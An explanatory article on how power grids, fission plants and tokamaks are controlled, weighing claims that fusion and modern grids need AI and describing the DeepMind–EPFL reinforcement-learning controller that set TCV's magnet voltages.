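# Delegating control of energy infrastructure and fusion research to AI systems

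## How power grids, power plants and fusion experiments are controlled

Power grids, power plants and fusion experiments all depend on control systems, which measure what a machine is doing and adjust generators, switches, valves or magnets to keep it within safe bounds. Most of this adjustment has long been automatic. James Watt fitted a spinning-ball speed regulator to his steam engines in the 1780s, and devices that do the same job control the turbines of large power stations today. Over the past decade, researchers have put growing effort into programs that learn from data how to respond and, more recently, into large language models that read alarms, run simulations and propose what to do next.

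Delegating control of energy infrastructure and fusion research to AI raises two questions. One is whether people need AI to understand, design and run physical systems as complicated as a fusion plant. The other is how much control of grids and plants might pass to AI, and what the people who control them now would still do. The answers depend on how people and machines currently divide the work.

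### The grid

An alternating-current grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators have to produce as much power as customers draw at every moment. Conventional generators on one grid turn in step, and their shared speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for North America. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each of the continent's four separate grids as one large machine. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the shortfall comes out of the energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds up the rotors and raises the frequency.

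A power grid can't run for long with too much or too little power. Too much can overheat wires or damage equipment, and too little can cause blackouts, as Chris Pilong, an engineer at the US grid operator PJM, explains in Science News Explores' *What is the electric grid?* When the grid's frequency falls, generators may disconnect to protect their turbines, which deepens the shortage and lowers the frequency further. The frequency usually falls because a generator suddenly stops supplying power, which happens daily, according to NERC.

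Several layers of control deal with these imbalances, each slower than the one before. The time bands for the middle rows below follow NERC.

| Layer | Time scale | Task | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds to seconds | Disconnect faulty equipment; shed customers in an extreme shortage | Equipment alone |
| Inertia and generator governors | First instant to about a minute | Slow, then stop, a change in frequency | Equipment alone |
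| Automatic generation control | New signals every few seconds, effect over 1–10 minutes | Return frequency to its target | Software, with a dispatcher who watches and adjusts |
| Dispatch | About 10 minutes to hours | Set each plant's output and rebuild reserves | Software calculates, operators supervise and correct |
| Planning | A day to many years | Schedule plants and repairs, decide what to build | People, with software |

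A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line. If the readings indicate a short circuit, the relay opens a circuit breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second. Other relays monitor the frequency and can disconnect blocks of customers that engineers have chosen in advance. The relays act without a human operator because the event is over before anyone could read a screen.

Governors work almost as fast. NERC compares them to cruise control in a car, because each one senses the local frequency and adjusts the supply of steam, water or fuel to its own turbine without instruction from a control centre. Engineers call the strength of this response "droop". At a typical droop of 5%, a governor would raise output by the generator's full capacity if frequency fell by 5%, or 3 Hz, so a fall of 0.06 Hz raises output by 2% of capacity. Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency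 below its target. They also need time to act, which the inertia of heavy rotors provides. Solar panels and batteries have no such rotating mass. The electronics that connect them to the grid can imitate it with varying success, but a grid with less inertia leaves less time for every other layer of control to act.

Automatic generation control (AGC) then brings the frequency back. Each area of the grid has an operator responsible for its balance, whose software calculates a figure called the area control error at least every six seconds. Leaving out small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula is

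$$\text{ACE} = (N_A - N_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

where $N_A$ is the net power actually flowing out of the area, $N_S$ is the scheduled flow, and $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency. $B$ is the support that the area owes the whole grid, in megawatts (MW) per 0.1 Hz, and is negative by convention. NERC works through an example in which an area with $B = -50$ has agreed to import 300 MW but is importing 310, while the frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW. The second works out at −5, and subtracting it leaves an error of −5 MW. So the area should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high, because its own shortfall is larger than the reduction it owes the others. The software sends raise or lower signals to power plants accordingly. Anyone with a pencil can check it.

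People become involved in control at the scale of minutes. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) allows for either manual or automated dispatch from a control centre at the AGC stage. It places economic dispatch, which means choosing the cheapest mix of plants that will meet demand, in the slower layer after that. The U.S. Department of Energy points out that actual demand differs from the forecast, so grid operators keep adjusting the mix and hold some capacity in reserve. In many electricity markets, an optimisation program recalculates the plants' output targets about every five minutes and sends them out electronically, and a control-room operator can intervene.

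In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, Kroposki divides a grid operator's job into day-ahead scheduling, dispatch during the day, and emergency operation, and says operators most need help in emergencies. Alarms can arrive at 1,000 an hour. Using the psychologist Gary Klein's 1993 model of expert judgement, Kroposki describes an operator who recognises a resemblance to an earlier case, checks the idea with a study or simulation, and then issues instructions.

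During the Texas cold spell of February 2021, demand reached 69 gigawatts, above the 67 that Kroposki gives for an extreme winter, while the cold knocked out power plants across the state. Control-room operators ordered utilities to disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid, before the frequency relays would have started disconnecting them automatically.

### A nuclear fission plant

A fission plant splits heavy atoms, usually uranium, in a chain reaction and turns the heat into electricity. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, slow or stop the reaction. While the plant runs steadily, automatic controllers keep quantities such as pressure and water level near their set values. Licensed operators start the reactor, change its power, carry out tests and respond to faults, mostly by following written procedures. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each operator.

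The protection system is separate from all of these controls. It has its own sensors, often four for each important quantity, and in many designs it shuts the reactor down as soon as two of the four readings cross a fixed threshold. The rods then drop into the core within seconds. The reactor is still dangerous after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive decay in the fuel initially produces roughly 6 or 7% of full power, so emergency cooling also starts automatically if needed. Operators confirm that these steps have happened and can trigger a shutdown by hand at any time.

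The protection system can always stop the reactor, but it cannot start it or decide that a doubtful reading is safe to ignore. Its thresholds are an example of operating limits, which are bounds on commands and plant conditions that a controller may not cross. Separate equipment or software enforces them. A learned controller could in principle work within such limits, as an ordinary one does, if engineers can specify the right limits beforehand.

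### A tokamak

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, whereas fission splits heavy ones. The fuel is usually two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, which fuse to make helium. Their nuclei repel each other electrically, so they fuse in useful numbers only at extremely high temperatures. The Joint European Torus (JET), a British-based machine that closed in 2023, reached more than 150 million °C, according to *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026). At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. No solid wall could hold the plasma, but it responds to magnetic fields. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses these fields to keep the plasma away from its walls.

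ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, will have three sets of main magnets. *«Искусственное солнце» всё ближе к запуску* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists 18 D-shaped coils around the ring, six large horizontal coils and a central solenoid. The D-shaped coils supply the strongest field, which runs the long way around the ring. The horizontal coils shape and position the plasma. The solenoid drives an electric current through the plasma, as one winding of a transformer drives current in the other. This current twists the magnetic field, which keeps the particles from drifting outward.

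The plasma is hard to control in large part because it carries current and exerts pressure, so any movement of the plasma alters the magnetic fields that confine it. Designers usually stretch its cross-section vertically to improve performance, but a stretched plasma that drifts slightly up or down tends to keep drifting faster unless the coils push it back within milliseconds. The steep drop in temperature and pressure from the core to the edge also drives turbulence, which lets heat escape.

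The tearing mode is an instability that matters especially for the experiments with AI. In a quiet plasma, the magnetic field lines lie on nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion bent into a ring. In a tearing mode, field lines break and rejoin to form closed pockets called magnetic islands, and heat escapes quickly across them. An island can grow, stop rotating and cause a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement in which the plasma releases its heat onto the wall and its current collapses, putting violent forces on the structure. Griffin and colleagues count disruptions among the biggest obstacles to a future power plant. A small experiment can withstand many disruptions, but a power plant would hold far more energy and have to run for long periods.

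The plasma control system is a set of computers meant to prevent all this. Sensors around the vessel measure magnetic fields, light, density and temperature. The computers use these readings to estimate the plasma's position and shape, compare the estimate with a target, and send new commands to the magnets, the gas valves and the heating systems (which fire beams of fast atoms or microwaves into the plasma). The fastest loops repeat this thousands of times a second. Engineers call this closed-loop control, meaning that measurements continually determine the next command without a person approving each one. Traditionally, engineers write and tune the equations that turn measurements into commands, often with separate ones for position, current and shape.

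The people do their work between pulses. A pulse, or shot, is a single run of the machine and lasts only seconds in many tokamaks. Before each pulse, the team decides how the plasma should evolve. Griffin and colleagues describe the choices this involves, including the coil currents and gas settings, and the need to balance proven settings against new ones. Afterwards, the team studies the data and revises the programme for the next pulse. Teams have little room for trial and error because most researchers share about ten leading machines worldwide. According to an ITER article on an April 2026 workshop, each pulse may explore only a narrow range of conditions, and ITER hopes to use AI to simulate pulses before running them.

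Machines have controlled the plasma during fusion pulses for decades, while people set the goal and the limits. This arrangement would be harder to maintain in a fusion power plant, because a pulse lasting hours or a plasma that runs continuously would leave a team few pauses in which to think.

### Where fusion power stands

No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. Physicists track progress with a ratio called Q, the fusion energy a plasma releases divided by the energy that goes in to heat it. Only one machine has achieved a Q above 1, as Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the blog of the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). That machine, the US National Ignition Facility, uses lasers and is not a tokamak. Q overstates the net energy produced because it leaves out the electricity that runs the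 lasers or magnets. A power plant needs a Q well above 1 to have electricity left to sell.

CFS is building a compact tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts to pass that mark. In late July 2026, its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was about 80% complete but gave no update on the completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. In January, the company was aiming for net energy in 2027 and for a first power plant, ARC, on the grid in the early 2030s, according to Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure*. These targets come from a company that is raising money, and SPARC has not yet produced a plasma.

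ITER is larger and slower. On 25 and 26 November 2026, crews lowered into place the seventh of the nine modules that form its ring. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives spring or the second quarter of 2027 as the expected date for the last two. Crews will then weld the ring into one sealed chamber. Assembly is about six months ahead of the schedule ITER adopted in 2024, but that schedule had already delayed the project. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* gives 2034 for the first research operation, 2036 for full magnetic energy and 2039 for deuterium-tritium fuel, four years later than the 2016 plan. ITER's goal is a Q of 10, but it will produce no electricity, as Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) notes. Britain's planned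 plant, STEP, should follow in the early 2040s.

Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so any claim about AI running one is a forecast. The evidence comes from smaller experimental tokamaks and simulations.

### Three kinds of machine control and four levels of delegation

"AI control" covers very different things, and it helps to separate how a controller works from how much authority it has.

Fixed-rule automation, such as the governor and the AGC formula, follows rules or equations that engineers wrote and can inspect. None of it is learned from training data, and an engineer can work out beforehand how it will respond to a given reading.

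A learned controller is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns measurements into commands. Training on recorded data or in a simulator sets those numbers. Many learned controllers are trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning (RL). The program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the highest total score. For a tokamak, the score might rise when the plasma keeps its intended shape and drop sharply when it touches the wall. The controller's performance therefore depends heavily on whether the score reflects what the engineers want and whether the simulator resembles the machine. Griffin and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, which has its own fusion team, report that RL has learned more effective control policies than traditional algorithms. They also describe ongoing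 work to help such controllers handle situations and reactors outside their training data.

An LLM agent is a large language model that plans steps, calls software tools and acts on the results. Kroposki describes a control-room design in which such a model searches the alarm database, runs simulations and suggests a response with the relevant operating procedure. The model's rules are no easier to inspect than those of any other neural network, but it can handle a much wider range of tasks, including reading a manual and requesting a power-flow calculation.

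A machine can have one of four levels of authority. At the first level, it only provides information. ITER's assistant Lucy, for example, finds engineering records for staff, and its answers don't trigger any commands. At the second, it recommends actions. In Kroposki's design, the screen shows that frequency is falling and offers to redispatch generation, and the operator answers yes or no. At the third, it acts within limits that people set and can revoke, as AGC does every few seconds. At the fourth, it sets its own goals and limits. For example, a program might decide how much risk of blackout a region should accept and rewrite the reserve requirements to match. None of the grid layers in the table operates at this fourth level.

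The type of controller doesn't determine how much authority it has. A governor, one of the simplest controllers, adjusts a turbine without human approval, while a sophisticated language model may be allowed only to print text. Kroposki traces AI in the industry back to the expert systems of the 1980s, which used if-then rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. Some newer controllers have no rules that an engineer can read, so confidence in them has to depend much more on testing, which covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

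The two newer kinds could also replace different parts of the existing arrangement. In a tokamak, a learned controller could replace the fixed rules that run fast control loops, which people never ran themselves. An LLM agent in a control room could take over the slower work of interpreting alarms, weighing options and choosing what to give up in an emergency, which people still do.

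## The argument that fusion and modern grids need machine cognition

Some of the people who build learned models for tokamaks and grids regard them as necessary, which is a stronger claim than calling them useful. On this view, fusion plants and modern grids need machine cognition, meaning programs that learn or reason and so can predict, choose and perhaps understand, where a governor or a protection relay only follows its rule. No single author sets out the whole argument, but the published statements fit together like this:

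1. Events in a plasma or on a grid happen faster than people can respond.
2. The variables, and the situations they can combine to produce, are too many for people to examine.
3. Full physics simulations could examine them in principle, but take too long.
4. So a machine that has learned from data must do the predicting and deciding, and perhaps the understanding too.

Princeton graduate students Andy Rothstein and Hiro Farre Kaga make the points about speed and slow simulations. They led the work on PACMAN, a framework that runs learned models on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Rothstein told SciTechDaily that a focused human operator responds in seconds, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. Farre Kaga calls learned models "the only way we have to model the plasma in millisecond times", a remark that also appears in Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for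 unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, makes the point about numbers for the grid. The Google DeepMind essay by Griffin and colleagues covers nearly all the premises for fusion. Griffin and colleagues write that scientists need to predict, control and understand plasma, and that much of its physics remains poorly understood. All of these people work on the technology they recommend, or for an organisation that does. Their involvement doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to check each premise separately.

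### Events that outpace people

The vertical drift of a stretched plasma is the clearest example of an event too fast for people. The magnetic force driving the plasma away from its balance point grows with the distance, so the displacement $z$ grows exponentially from its starting value $z_0$:

$$z(t) = z_0\,e^{\gamma t}$$

The growth rate $\gamma$ depends on the machine and on the plasma's shape. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha et al., 2026) reports rates of 417 to 470 per second for a simulated plasma like those in MAST-U, a British tokamak. At 450 per second, the drift doubles every $\ln 2/450$ seconds, or about 1.5 ms. A drift of 1 millimetre would reach 10 centimetres in about 10 ms, before anyone could notice it.

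Conventional feedback loops have long handled this problem. MAST-U has a pair of coils for the purpose. *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026), which describes software for planning tokamak pulses, models their controller with a single equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$V = K_P\,\delta + K_I \int \delta\,dt + K_D\,\frac{d\delta}{dt}, \qquad \delta = I_p\,(z_{\text{target}} - z)$$

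where $V$ is the voltage sent to the coils and $I_p$ is the current in the plasma. The first term pushes back in proportion to the error, the second corrects an error that persists, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. People choose the three gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, controllers send a new command every 0.5 ms. A drift growing at 450 per second increases by only about a quarter in that time, so the error is still small when the correction arrives.

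PACMAN is too slow to control vertical drifts, which can develop and end a plasma in less than a millisecond. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2025) calls it "inappropriate" for the task. Small neural networks can run much faster than PACMAN's full cycle, and some have controlled tokamak magnets, but the fastest routine task in the machine was already being done without them.

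Engineers can also slow the drift. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026) gives sample growth rates of 100–400 per second for DIII-D, about 20 for South Korea's KSTAR and 5–20 for ITER. The drift tends to be slower in large or thick-walled machines because the moving plasma induces currents in the surrounding metal that resist the motion. *Compact Experimental Negative TriAngUlarity Reactor (CENTAUR)* (2026), a design study for a small tokamak, includes tungsten plates to help stabilise the plasma and estimates a growth rate of about 12 per second. Even at 5 per second, a drift would grow almost 150-fold in one second, so the premise about human reaction time holds for all of these machines.

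Sometimes the obstacle is electrical. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) simulates plasmas like those planned for ARC, CFS's proposed power plant, with control coils outside the vacuum vessel and a 500-volt supply. The controller kept control of a plasma whose drift initially grew at 8.9 per second, although the voltage stayed at its limit for the first 1.5 seconds. At 11.2 per second, it lost control within 0.8 seconds because 500 volts was too little to counter the drift. A better program would have had the same voltage limit, though it might have steered the plasma away from that shape beforehand. Engineers could also rule the shape out at the design stage.

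On the grid, fixed-rule automation already handles the fastest events, and much of the work left to people is slower. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) gives the example of operators who can have as little as three hours to review data for electricity markets. That may be tight when there is a lot of data, but the difficulty is the amount of work rather than reaction speed.

Speed is therefore a good argument for automation, but it favours a neural network over an equation only where nobody can write an equation that works. It also counts against putting an LLM agent in the fast control loops. Agnello, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* that large language models take seconds to answer, while real-time plasma control needs responses within milliseconds or less.

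### Too many variables and scenarios

Grid planners have to allow for uncertain demand, weather and generation, and Hamann argues that the plausible combinations run into the billions. "Today we only analyze a few," he said in a July 2026 speech reported in Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*, before concluding that AI "must come in". His slides put the number of scenarios analyzed today in the thousands.

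A grid with 10,000 components, counting lines, transformers and generators, can lose one of them in 10,000 ways, two in about 50 million ways and three in about 167 billion ways. Grid operators manage by testing a chosen subset of these combinations. Reliability rules generally require a grid to survive the loss of any single major component, and conventional software checks those cases.

Whether a subset of scenarios is enough depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose planners draw 10,000 scenarios at random, and 5% of all possible scenarios would overload a particular line. Their estimate of that share would usually fall between about 4.6% and 5.4%, whether the full set contained a million scenarios or a billion. But if one scenario in a million would black out the region, 10,000 draws would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Planners would need about 3 million draws for a 95%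 chance of seeing it once. Choosing scenarios that look dangerous improves the odds only if planners already suspect where the danger lies. So Hamann's argument is strong for rare, unsuspected combinations and much weaker for everyday overloads.

His proposed remedy is a learned model of the grid that predicts voltages and power flows without solving the physics equations for each case. According to Stony Brook University, this approach has shown the potential to speed up some analyses by as much as 1,000 times. At that speed, the computing time needed for thousands of scenarios would cover millions, which is still far short of billions. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year project that aims to build a model that can simulate 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second.

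Accuracy is the harder problem, because rare scenarios are the most likely to be missing from the training data. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* acknowledges that predicting the behaviour of entirely unfamiliar grid layouts "remains an open challenge". Agnello and colleagues, writing about fusion, warn that many AI models give confident predictions outside the range where they are valid. Planners could use a learned model to pick out suspicious scenarios and then check those with a conventional solver. The solver would expose false alarms, but not dangerous scenarios that the learned model had passed as safe.

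For fusion, Griffin and colleagues write that traditional control algorithms often struggle with millions of interacting plasma variables. A controller seldom has to track so many. The vertical loop on MAST-U, for instance, reduces the plasma's entire current distribution to its average height. This simplification works when physicists know which few quantities matter, and in some cases they don't. Rothstein and colleagues used machine learning to predict sporadic bursts of energy from the edge of one type of plasma because the physics isn't yet understood well enough for a simple predictive model. This gap in understanding is a better reason to use machine learning than the number of variables, and it would apply even to a system with few of them.

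### Simulations that take too long

The most detailed plasma simulations track both the fast motion of electrons and the slow evolution of the whole plasma. According to Griffin and colleagues, they take weeks to run on a large supercomputer, or many months for scientists without one. They are therefore too slow to control a pulse that may last only seconds.

Some physics codes also run fast enough to use during a pulse, so it doesn't follow that learned models are "the only way" to model a plasma in milliseconds. Rothstein and colleagues list two such codes among PACMAN's inputs. Real-time EFIT works out the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements in under 1 ms, and TORBEAM calculates where the heating microwaves deposit their energy, updating every 20 ms. *New magnetic real time shape control for MAST* (2013) reports that engineers had already used real-time EFIT to control the plasma's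 shape in the 2011–12 experiments on MAST, the predecessor of MAST-U.

Farre Kaga's remark is more defensible if it refers to forecasts, because real-time EFIT estimates the plasma's present shape and can't predict whether an instability will appear a fifth of a second later. Even for forecasts, "only" is too strong. The 2019 conference abstract *Machine learning plasma profile prediction for model-predictive control at DIII-D* describes real-time physics models as "not always accurate" in the conditions of interest, which implies that they exist. The abstract presents a learned model that makes a prediction in under 100 microseconds. On that account, the choice is between fast models of differing accuracy, and experiments can show which is better.

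A controller can also work without a forecast. For vertical control, it measures the error, pushes back and measures again, without simulating the plasma. This works as long as each correction arrives in time and the error is reversible. A tearing mode is harder to treat this way. Farre Kaga told SciTechDaily that conventional controllers detect the mode only after it has begun, when suppressing it can greatly reduce performance. A learned model in one of the PACMAN experiments gave about 200 ms of warning. For tearing modes, the ability to predict is a considerably stronger argument for learned models than reaction time is.

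### Control, prediction, design and understanding

"Fusion needs AI" can mean that people need AI to control the machine, predict its behaviour, design it or understand it. Writers often move between these claims, but evidence for one may not support another.

Control doesn't require understanding. Watt's governors had regulated steam engines for some eighty years before the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical theory of their stability in 1868. Learned prediction doesn't require learned control either. In the tearing-mode experiment, a neural network estimated the risk, and a fixed rule redirected one microwave source when the estimate passed 10%, a second when it passed 20%, and so on. An engineer could read that rule and change the thresholds, even though nobody could read the network in the same way.

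AI can also help to design a controller that contains no AI. Li and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Sapient Intelligence, had a group of language-model agents write and test controllers for the simulated MAST-U plasma. The agents selected a conventional design, built from the same kind of proportional and derivative terms as the equation above. It kept the plasma within limits for 1,264 of 1,500 time steps, compared with 1,222 for a controller modelled on MAST-U's own and 1,039 with no feedback. None of the three met the benchmark's standard for acceptable control, and both feedback controllers read the plasma's true state from the simulator, which no real machine could supply. The slight improvement is some evidence that AI can help with design, but not that a tokamak needs AI in its control loop.

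The claim about understanding is the most ambitious and the least precise. Jeff Schneider, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, says that AI working with scientists can reason about all the data and hypotheses, and design experiments faster than individual scientists can. The result might be a theory that physicists can follow, or only a program that predicts well. Whether accurate prediction amounts to understanding is a separate problem, which is easier to see when learned models are used to design machines. A plant might run safely without a complete theory of turbulence, as Watt's engines ran without Maxwell's theory of governors.

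### Progress without AI

Fusion research has long made progress with little or no help from machine learning. Griffin and colleagues, who favour more AI, describe about 70 years of "fairly steady progress" and suggest that in most fields such progress would have solved the main problems decades ago. JET produced a record amount of fusion energy in its final experiments in 2023. Conventional feedback kept plasmas in position for most of this history.

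A stellarator, like a tokamak, confines plasma in a ring, but it twists the magnetic field with specially shaped coils and needs no large current in the plasma. This removes the main cause of disruptions. The coils of Wendelstein 7-X, a German stellarator that began operating in 2015, have shapes that nobody could have found by hand. Physicists found them with optimisation programs, which repeatedly adjusted the magnetic field and recalculated how well it would confine a plasma. The programs solved equations that people had written and did not learn from data, so "machine cognition" overstates what they did.

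The National Ignition Facility is a more mixed example. In December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule that released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, the first result with Q above 1. The designers relied mainly on physics simulations and many years of earlier shots. Researchers at the same laboratory used machine learning to estimate the chance of success beforehand, but the design didn't come from AI.

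The weakness of this counterargument is that nobody has yet built a working fusion power plant. Conventional methods were sufficient for plasmas that last seconds or minutes and for single laser shots, but a power plant has to avoid damaging instabilities for months. Success under easier conditions doesn't mean the same methods will be enough.

### Too little of the right data

The conditions of a power plant are also a problem for AI, because learned models need examples of them. Agnello and colleagues call data scarce, but Egemen Kolemen, the Princeton professor who supervised the PACMAN work, has argued that data are a strength of the field. In slides from 2023, he wrote that fusion has "huge amounts of data", more than a central processor could take in during a pulse.

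Fusion experiments produce enormous streams of raw sensor readings, but people have checked and labelled few of them. Griffin and colleagues report that well-validated datasets can be as small as a few hundred or a few thousand pulses. Because experiments are expensive, teams tend to choose ones they expect to succeed, and the results cluster around familiar conditions. The training data therefore include few examples of the failures that a model would have to prevent. Data on materials for a future plant are even scarcer, because few facilities can produce neutrons with the intensity and energies that the plant's walls would face.

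One partial remedy, cited by Agnello and colleagues, is to have a physics simulation supply the basic behaviour and a neural network learn only the remaining error, which took a few hundred pulses of training data. As another, Schneider wants the US government to buy more experimental time for AI-guided data collection and, later, to build machines designed to run many experiments quickly. That proposal fits poorly with the idea that AI is what fusion lacks, because more experiments would also speed up conventional research, and it would be hard to tell how much of any progress came from the AI.

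Although some of them work for AI companies, Agnello and colleagues conclude in a paper written after a 2025 round table that AI tools are not the best way to tackle every problem in fusion. One example is surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slow simulations. By the time researchers have assembled the training data for one, they have often found the answer they wanted by conventional means. The paper does call AI "the most effective way" to predict and avoid instabilities, but it also doubts whether tokamak operators will accept AI in direct control, given the problems of trust and transparency.

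### Necessary, or faster and cheaper

Many statements that sound like claims of necessity are about speed. In the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *AI has star power to accelerate fusion*, the computer scientist Lorenzo Zanisi says that fusion "needs AI to reach the goal of commercial electricity faster", which leaves open the possibility of reaching it more slowly without AI. Schneider says the traditional approach, in which one scientist tests one hypothesis at a time, "has worked in the past, but it is too slow".

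Speed makes machine cognition necessary only when every other method would miss a deadline. In a plasma, physics sets that deadline, and a controller that takes a second to respond to a vertical drift is useless. A controller that uses a fixed equation can respond in time, so learned control isn't necessary for this task. The case for learned prediction is stronger where conventional sensors detect a problem only after the damage has started.

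Even then, operators may be able to run plasmas further from their stability limit. COTS Journal's *New technique allows sustaining fusion plasmas near peak performance in real time* describes how operators traditionally handle vertical stability, by shutting a stretched plasma down just before it becomes too unstable to hold. Jayson Barr and Brian Sammuli trained a neural network to estimate the growth rate of the instability every millisecond, and used the estimates to keep the plasma running close to the limit. A plant without such a system could run a less stretched plasma and accept lower output, but it is unknown whether it could still sell electricity at a profit. If it couldn't, commercial fusion would need AI even though a plasma could run without it.

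People set most of the remaining deadlines on the grid. Hamann says the simulation studies for connecting a data centre take months or sometimes years without AI, and his team can now do them in minutes. Utilities connected large customers for a century with slower methods, so the task itself doesn't require learned models. They may become necessary to meet a particular connection date if demand grows faster than engineers can complete the studies. More engineers, more computing power or a later date could also solve that problem, though each has drawbacks.

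## Tokamak experiments in which AI controlled the magnets

A fixed equation can keep a stretched plasma from drifting into the wall, but Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, used a neural network to reduce design effort. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes the usual procedure. Engineers first calculate the coil currents that should produce the plasma they want. They then design separate feedback loops for its height, radial position and current, taking care that the loops don't disturb one another, and usually add an outer loop to correct the shape. Whenever the target shape changes, experts have to redo much of this work. The team wanted a single network that engineers could retrain by restating the goal.

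In 1995, Bishop and colleagues used a small neural network in a tokamak control loop to estimate the plasma's position and shape, but an ordinary feedback controller still determined the response. The 2022 network set the magnet voltages itself, and later experiments on other machines built on it.

### How DeepMind and EPFL trained the controller

EPFL's tokamak, TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable), is a small research machine with a vessel 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. Its 19 control coils can produce an unusually wide range of plasma shapes.

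All the training took place in a simulator, which calculates how the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma respond to a set of voltages, and finds the plasma shape at which magnetic force balances pressure. To stay fast enough for training, it doesn't calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma. Instead, it represents that physics with a few adjustable parameters, whose true values during a pulse are unknown. The team therefore drew new values at random for each simulated run, from ranges seen in past experiments, and hid them from the controller, so that only a controller that could handle the whole range would score well. The team also added noise and delays measured on the real sensors and power supplies.

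To define the reward, engineers listed their goals, such as a plasma current and a series of points on the plasma's boundary. At each step, the software turned the error on each goal into a score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores into one number. In some tasks it used a weighted geometric mean, which penalizes neglect of any one goal more than an ordinary average does. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5, but their equally weighted geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. A perfect second of control earned 100 points. If the simulated plasma broke an operating limit, such as a maximum coil current, or entered conditions that the simulator modeled poorly, the run ended with a large penalty.

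The training used two neural networks. The actor read the measurements and chose the voltages. The critic estimated how much reward would follow from that choice:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the plasma and machine at step $t$, $a_t$ is the set of voltages, $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Steps were 0.1 milliseconds apart, so a reward 10 ms in the future counted for $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of an immediate one. The software repeatedly corrected the critic using rewards from the simulator, and adjusted the actor towards voltages to which the critic assigned high values.

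The actor had 266,280 parameters and no memory of earlier measurements, because it had to produce each set of voltages on TCV's control computer within 50 microseconds. The critic ran only during training, where this limit didn't apply, so it could have 718,337 parameters and a memory. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once.

On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the actor at a preset time. The actor then read 34 magnetic flux loops, 38 magnetic field probes and the 19 coil currents, compared them with the targets, and set the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It computed the voltages directly from the raw signals, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape as a conventional system does. The team did not adjust the network after training it in the simulator, an approach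 called zero-shot transfer.

### The plasmas it held

In its first test, the network took control 87 ms into the pulse. It raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kiloamperes (kA), stretched the plasma, moved it 10 cm vertically and then reduced the current to shut down safely. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kA in current and 2 cm in shape reasonable. The table gives the root-mean-square error, an average that gives more weight to large errors, for this test and four harder ones.

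| Plasma | Error in current (kA) | Error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| First test sequence | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Height 1.9 times the width | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D shape ("negative triangularity") | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake" | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The snowflake has two X-points, places where the magnetic boundary of the plasma crosses itself, and spreads the hot exhaust over several parts of the wall. The network moved the two points from 34 cm apart to 6.6 cm apart, with an error of 3.7 cm in their positions. The tall plasma was the hardest to hold in place. Without control, its vertical drift would have doubled every half a millisecond, a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second and about three times that of the simulated MAST-U plasmas described earlier.

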